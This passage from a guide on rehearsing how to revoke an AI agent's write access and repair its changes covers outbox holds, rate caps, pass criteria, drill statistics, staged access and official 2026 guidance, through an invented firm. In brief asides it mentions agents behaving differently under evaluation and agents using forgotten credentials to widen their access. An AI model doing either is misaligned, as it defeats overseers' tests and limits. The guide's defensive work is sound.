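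Soft deletion is easier to enforce in Gmail. The "gmail.modify" permission lets an application read and send mail but not bypass the bin to delete it permanently. Only full access allows that, and Google tells developers to request full access only if they need it.

An agent that sends email through an API may bypass a delayed outbox that is built into an email program, just as the deletion at PocketOS bypassed the dashboard's 48-hour undo. Outlook has two such delays. The classic version has a rule that holds all outgoing messages for up to 120 minutes, according to Microsoft. The new version has an "undo send" setting that waits at most 10 seconds, and a support answer on Microsoft's site says the longer rule is not available there.

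A rule in the mail service itself is safer. Microsoft's *Use mail flow rules for message approval scenarios in Exchange Online* explains how to hold every external message from a named sender until a manager approves it. The agent needs its own address, or the rule would also hold messages from the employee whose address it shares. If the manager neglects a request, it expires after two days, but the service processes expired requests only every seven days. The customer may therefore be left waiting for up to nine days before the sender learns that the message never left.

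Approval also takes a lot of attention. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded agent runs, their strictest session rule would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 ordinary runs, about 1.6 per run. That may be tolerable for long tasks, but not for a busy mailbox. If an agent writes five messages a minute and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them would occupy two and a half people full time. They would probably start approving messages unread. Approval suits rare, costly actions such as payments, while a delay is more practical for routine replies.

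Caps need no attention until the agent reaches them, but a poorly designed cap can allow more damage than intended. Suppose a firm allows 60 messages an hour and resets the count on the hour. An agent that starts sending five wrong replies a minute at 9:48 could send 60 by 10:00 and another 60 by 10:12. Similarly, if a firm limits each refund to €50 but sets no daily total, 100 wrong refunds could cost it €5,000.

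### The invented firm's outbox

The hypothetical firm's agent can send five messages a minute, and the firm is considering a 10-minute hold on outgoing messages. In the firm's revocation drill, the agent kept writing to the customer database for 16 minutes after the order to stop. The firm assumes for now that cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox would take as long.

Let *q* be the number of messages per minute, *t* the minutes the agent keeps writing them and *h* the length of the hold. If *t* is longer than *h*, then when the agent stops,

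*q* × *h* messages are still in the outbox and *q* × (*t* − *h*) have left.

In 16 minutes the agent writes 80 messages. The firm can delete the last 50, which are still in the outbox, but the first 30 have been sent. If the fault began 20 minutes before the order, the agent has been writing bad messages for 36 minutes. It has written 180, of which 130 have been sent.

The 50 held messages are still waiting to be sent when the agent stops, and the oldest is due to go out at that moment. Five more go out every minute while the operator looks for the right page. After ten minutes all 50 have been sent, and the hold has only delayed them.

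The firm can do better by freezing the outbox before it revokes access. Suppose the operator does this four minutes after the order.

| Situation | Messages written | Already gone | Available to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault begins at the order, no freeze | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Fault begins 20 minutes earlier, no freeze | 180 | 130 | 50 |
| Fault begins 20 minutes earlier, outbox frozen 4 minutes after the order | 180 | 70 | 110 |

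The freeze prevents 60 messages from being sent because anything the agent writes in its last 12 minutes stays in the outbox. This works only if the agent can't release the outbox. The freeze also delays correct replies until somebody separates them from the bad ones.

The firm would need to hold messages for 36 minutes to catch all 180 without a freeze, or for 24 minutes with a freeze at four minutes. Customers who normally wait half a day for an answer may not notice either delay. But even ten minutes may be too long for a customer locked out of an account, so the firm could let employees send urgent replies themselves.

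### Rehearsing the response

An organisation can rehearse its response to an external effect, but the drill does not show that it could reverse the harm. Messages in the drill go to test addresses, no real money moves, and nobody makes a bad decision because of a wrong message.

To test whether staff can intercept a held message, the tester has the agent write 20 numbered messages to addresses the firm owns, one with a wrong refund amount. The person on duty has to find and delete that message before it leaves, without blocking the other 19. If the firm uses an approval rule, the tester should also find out who can see the waiting messages. Microsoft's *Moderated recipients in Exchange Online* explains that these messages stay in a system mailbox until a moderator acts or the request expires.

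The firm can also practise recalling a message sent to a colleague. Microsoft lists a known problem with shared mailboxes, such as one for customer support. Staff can recall a message sent from one, but they can't open the report on whether the recall worked. An administrator can find the result in the details of the message trace entry, but the entry's main status is "Failed" even after a successful recall. Somebody who didn't know this might waste time during a real incident repeating a recall that had worked.

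**Sending a correction.** The agent sends a wrong message to ten test addresses. Staff then use the mail log to find out who received it, write a correction and send it. The tester checks that each address received the correction once and that the text identifies the earlier message it corrects. A hurried employee may put all ten addresses in the "To" line, which in a real incident would show customers each other's addresses. The drill measures how quickly staff send a correction, but not whether customers would read it in time.

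In the payment company's test mode, the tester has the agent make a payment, restores the agent to an earlier checkpoint, and lets it continue. If the service's records show a second payment, the firm has the fault that Zheng and colleagues describe. Staff then refund the duplicate and check that the original payment is intact. They should also try the refund twice, because an employee might click the button again.

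**Deciding whom to notify.** In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident without touching any system. For the hypothetical firm, it could begin at 16:40 on a Friday, when somebody notices that the agent has shared a folder of 300 customers' details with an unknown address. Ten minutes later, the person running the exercise adds that somebody has opened the folder twice. Staff have to decide:

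- who contacts the recipient, and what they ask for;
- who tells the customers, and how soon;
- whether the law requires the firm to notify a regulator, and by what deadline;
- which insurers, banks or business partners need to know;
- who makes these decisions if the managing director can't be reached.

Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's external commitments should remain traceable to the internal records that authorised them. Staff can test this in the exercise by using only the logs to find out why the agent shared the folder and what else it sent that day. They should also write the message to customers and look up the real out-of-hours telephone numbers, since a missing number is easy to fix during the exercise.

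## Deciding what write access to grant and when to test again

After the rehearsals, the organisation has timings, record counts and some unanswered questions, and must decide what the agent may change. Before the first drill, it should write down which results count as a pass, because people who have spent weeks setting up an agent can easily talk themselves into accepting a 40-minute revocation window after a drill produces one.

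### Setting the pass criteria

The criteria should depend on how much damage the organisation can repair. With its script, one employee at the hypothetical firm could restore about 2,600 customer records a day, but the firm has tested the script on only 480. It therefore decides that a fault may damage at most 1,200 records. At 30 changes a minute, the agent would do that in 40 minutes. The firm allows 20 minutes for noticing the fault, 5 for acting on it and 15 for the revocation window, which leads to these invented criteria:

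| What the firm measures | Needed to pass | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation window | 15 minutes or less in every drill | The firm's share of the 40 minutes |
| Changes after the order to stop | 600 or fewer | 20 minutes at 30 changes a minute |
| Time from the report to a checked repair | 4 working hours | 1,200 records should take a little over three |
| Later work lost | None | Staff may not notice which of their edits have gone |
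| Credentials and tasks left over | None unexplained | Any one of them could restart the damage |

An unclear result should not count as a pass. In the firm's first drill, the customer database met both limits on revocation, but the vendor couldn't show whether any bulk jobs were waiting, so the database did not meet the last criterion. If the firm overlooked such gaps, the services with the poorest records would be the easiest to approve. Wrongly granting access can damage data, while withholding it unnecessarily only delays a project. The firm can still look for the missing evidence or remove the permission it relates to.

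The organisation should also keep the results of failed drills. If a service fails twice and then passes with the same settings, the pass alone is misleading.

### How much a few passes prove

Suppose revocation fails in a fraction *f* of real emergencies. The chance that *n* independent drills all pass is then (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

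*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Passes in a row, with no failures | Failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After ten passes, the failure rate could still be 26%, because a service with that failure rate would pass ten drills in a row about 5% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the drills are independent, but repeats of one set-up are not. Waghmare and Sufi ran 16 recovery scenarios with two sample texts each, then repeated the whole set. They describe these 64 runs as 16 types of scenario, not as 64 independent tests. Similarly, thirty drills with the same operator, account and time of day would give little evidence of how a deputy would perform on a Sunday. The organisation learns more by varying the conditions, including the age of the agent's token.

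One attempt is usually enough to test whether a credential can delete a folder, because the result will stay the same unless somebody changes the settings. Timings and staff performance vary more, so they need more trials. A script can repeat the timed revocation overnight, but only staff drills show whether the person on duty can find the right page. Few organisations will run 59 drills, so most also need to limit the damage if revocation fails.

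### Limits that work even if revocation fails

Narrower permissions prevent some kinds of damage. If the agent's credential can't delete records, the firm doesn't have to rehearse recovering records the agent deleted, though it should check that the service blocks deletions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends such built-in limits over written instructions to the agent. But NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

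If revocation fails, an expiring credential limits how long the agent keeps its access. A credential that expires at 17:00 stops working then, even if nobody has noticed the failure, provided the agent can't renew it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. The organisation can test expiry by letting a credential expire and then trying to use it. Expiry won't stop work the agent has already queued, and somebody has to issue the next credential.

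The limit South suggests on the number of operations doesn't depend on timing. The service has to enforce it, and the tester should check that it does by attempting one more change than the limit allows.

None of these limits makes a single irreversible action safe. An agent limited to one email a day can still send a customer's medical history to a stranger. For such actions, the organisation has to withhold the permission or require a person's approval.

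### Granting access in stages

A staged grant lets the organisation use the agent before it has all the evidence for wider access.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look things up | An inventory of credentials; the service refuses every attempted write; revocation ends reading too |
| Drafts | Prepare changes that a person applies | The agent can't send or apply anything with any credential it can reach; somebody has time to read the drafts |
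| Writes to a limited set | Make restorable changes to chosen records or folders | Revocation and repair both pass; the limits work; the agent can't delete the backups |
| Wider writes | Change more records or more types of data | Repair passes at the larger scale; varied drills pass; staff can explain every change from the limited stage |

The agent should move up one stage at a time, separately for each service. An organisation can also widen access by adding users or tools. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced coding agents from October 2025, according to IMDA. It started with its own employees on low-risk systems and did not let the agents use MCP servers. During that phase, it began setting up central logging and a controlled way to connect approved MCP servers, before it started extending access to other agencies.

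Sorting tasks into stages requires judging which changes are reversible. Dayos, an automation company whose case study appears in the same framework, scored its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent completes 60% of requests without an engineer, proposes fixes for another 30% and leaves 10% to people. The first group includes password resets and access requests, which Dayos calls fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi would put changes to access and credentials in R3 (hard to recover). Their label seems safer, because somebody who gains access through a mistaken reset can use it before anyone reverses the reset.

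### What official guidance recommends

The main official documents of 2026 recommend these precautions but don't require them. An organisation may still have duties under data protection law, a contract or an insurance policy.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, increasing their access gradually and reducing it after failures. They want organisations to revoke elevated rights as soon as a task no longer needs them, and to require human approval before an agent deletes critical records. They also recommend "rollback", by which they mean returning the agent to an earlier version that behaved well. That would not restore a customer's phone number that the agent had changed, although elsewhere they ask for reversibility after a task has run.

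The guidance tells organisations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from the compromise of an agent, which is the closest it comes to recommending a rehearsal. Practising how to revoke an agent's access and repair its changes would be a reasonable way to follow that advice. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out letting an agent edit most customer databases.

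IMDA recommends time-limited permissions, gradual rollout and procedures for taking a faulty agent offline. Its list of pre-deployment tests covers whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy, uses tools correctly and handles errors, but not how quickly access ends or whether staff can repair the data. Neither IMDA nor the Australian-led guidance gives a maximum revocation window, a number of drills, or a way to check that restoring data has kept later work.

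American guidance is less settled. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including shutting down undesired activity and verifying containment before an agent resumes. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to those that deploy such agents. NIST's project on agent identity began with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project is still collecting comments, so it has no finished standard for a small firm to test against.

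### Whether the rehearsal is worth its cost

The time required is a serious objection for a small organisation. Suppose the invented firm spends 44 hours: 8 on the inventory, 8 on test accounts, 12 on revocation drills, 12 on the repair script and its test, and 4 on practising its response to external effects. If a fault then damages 1,080 records, the script saves about 33 hours compared with repairing them by hand, which is less than the firm spent preparing. If a fault reached all 12,000 records, repairing them by hand would take 400 hours, and the script would save several times the preparation time.

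A firm that can't spare 44 hours for testing can limit the agent to writing drafts, which is better than granting wide access untested. It then needs only the inventory and a test that tries to send or change something using the agent's credentials, which might take a day or two.

A rehearsal can also create false confidence. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a system's controls may not all cover the same action. For example, a checkpoint may apply to deleting files but not to sending messages, and a rollback may restore a code repository but leave a sent message public. A manager who hears that "the agent passed" may assume the result covers a service nobody tested. The record of a pass should therefore name the credential, permissions, service, plan and people involved, and state when the pass expires.

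The Australian-led guidance warns that agents may also behave differently during evaluation. This matters much more for estimating how often an agent makes mistakes than for measuring the revocation window, because the test script keeps sending requests whatever the agent does. A good revocation result is therefore no evidence that the agent will behave well with live data.

Some security specialists would put the effort into architecture instead. NIST argues for separate agent identities, short-lived credentials and narrow permissions. These specialists are right that architecture should come first. Removing a permission takes less work than rehearsing how to repair everything it could damage, and irreversible actions may have no repair to rehearse.

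But architectural limits can fail in ways that appear only when an agent tries to exceed them, as PocketOS learned from a token it thought was for web domains. IMDA itself advises organisations that deploy the agent platform OpenClaw to attempt forbidden actions and check that the restrictions work. It also describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an agent at the property company City Developments Limited. Knovel used seven user accounts across four business areas and asked indirect questions about data that each account wasn't supposed to see. A firm could test write access in a similar way, by trying each forbidden change with each credential. A firm with time for only one test should narrow the permissions and then try to get around them.

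### When to test again

A pass applies to the arrangement the organisation tested, and several ordinary changes can invalidate it.

| What changed | What might be different | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions or tools | The agent can cause effects that the inventory lacks | The inventory, the forbidden actions and a repair of any new type of change |
| Model | The agent works faster, retries more or delegates more | The rate limit and the test for work in flight |
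| Vendor or plan | Tokens, restore functions and retention periods | Everything |
| Token policy | The revocation window | The timed revocation |
| Staff | Nobody on duty has the right permission or practice | A drill led by the new person |
| Automations or linked systems | Repairs spread or trigger messages | The repair and the check for external effects |
| An incident or unexplained change | One of the firm's assumptions was wrong | The part that failed, then a full drill |

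IMDA recommends listing the events that trigger a review and matching the depth of the review to the risk. It suggests a lighter review for a small change to the agent's instructions and a full one for a new model. The organisation can move the agent back one stage until it passes the new test.

Vendors may change a model or how they handle tokens without telling customers, so the organisation should also retest on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months. It should also run a weekly script that compares the tool list and token lifetimes with the last recorded ones.

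IMDA also warns that staff who rely on agents may forget how to do the work themselves. People may then hesitate to stop a faulty agent because they can't manage without it. The organisation can test whether staff can still do the work by switching the agent off for a morning.

### The invented firm's decisions

The hypothetical firm makes a separate decision for each service. As before, all the results and product features are invented.

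For the **support mailbox**, the firm lets the agent write drafts but not send them. In the first drill, an email the agent had scheduled went out after the firm revoked its access, and the firm has only assumed how long the mailbox takes to cut the agent off. The firm also can't recall a wrong message once customers have received it. The agent works through a separate program that can only save drafts, and every test attempt to send a message fails. Employees send the replies. The firm records how often they change drafts and how long they spend reading them, because IMDA treats few changes and very short reviews as possible signs that people are approving without checking.

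For the customer database, the firm allows writes to a limited set. It has run four drills with different people at different hours. The slowest operator took 5 minutes and the longest revocation window was 13, so the agent could have made at most 540 changes after the order, within the limit of 600. The test still didn't pass because the firm was uncertain about bulk jobs. The firm removes the bulk-update permission from the agent's credential, confirms that the service refuses a bulk update, and gets the vendor's confirmation that single changes never enter the queue. It then repeats the drill and the repair, and both pass.

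Even if all five revocation drills were independent, the failure rate could still be about 45%. The firm therefore also limits what the agent can do. The agent may change only phone numbers, in 500 chosen records, while employees handle email addresses, new records and deletions. The database accepts at most 200 changes a day, which one employee could repair by hand in a working day. Each afternoon somebody checks 20 of the day's changes. If the agent made 200 changes and a tenth were wrong, the check would have nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one error.

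Phone numbers are personal data, so this goes further than a strict reading of the Australian-led advice allows. The managing director accepts the remaining risk in writing. The firm must repeat the repair test with 2,600 damaged records before it extends the agent's access to all 12,000.

For the **shared drive**, the agent can't edit existing documents. In the repair test it made wrong changes to 20 documents, and colleagues later edited six of them. The drive's version history could restore only whole documents, so those six failed the criterion on later work. The agent may read the documents and save proposed versions as new files in one folder, with outside sharing switched off. The tester confirms that it can't edit anything outside that folder. An employee copies the accepted changes into the originals. The firm will reconsider if the drive gains a way to merge versions, or if the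 firm can give the agent documents that nobody else edits.
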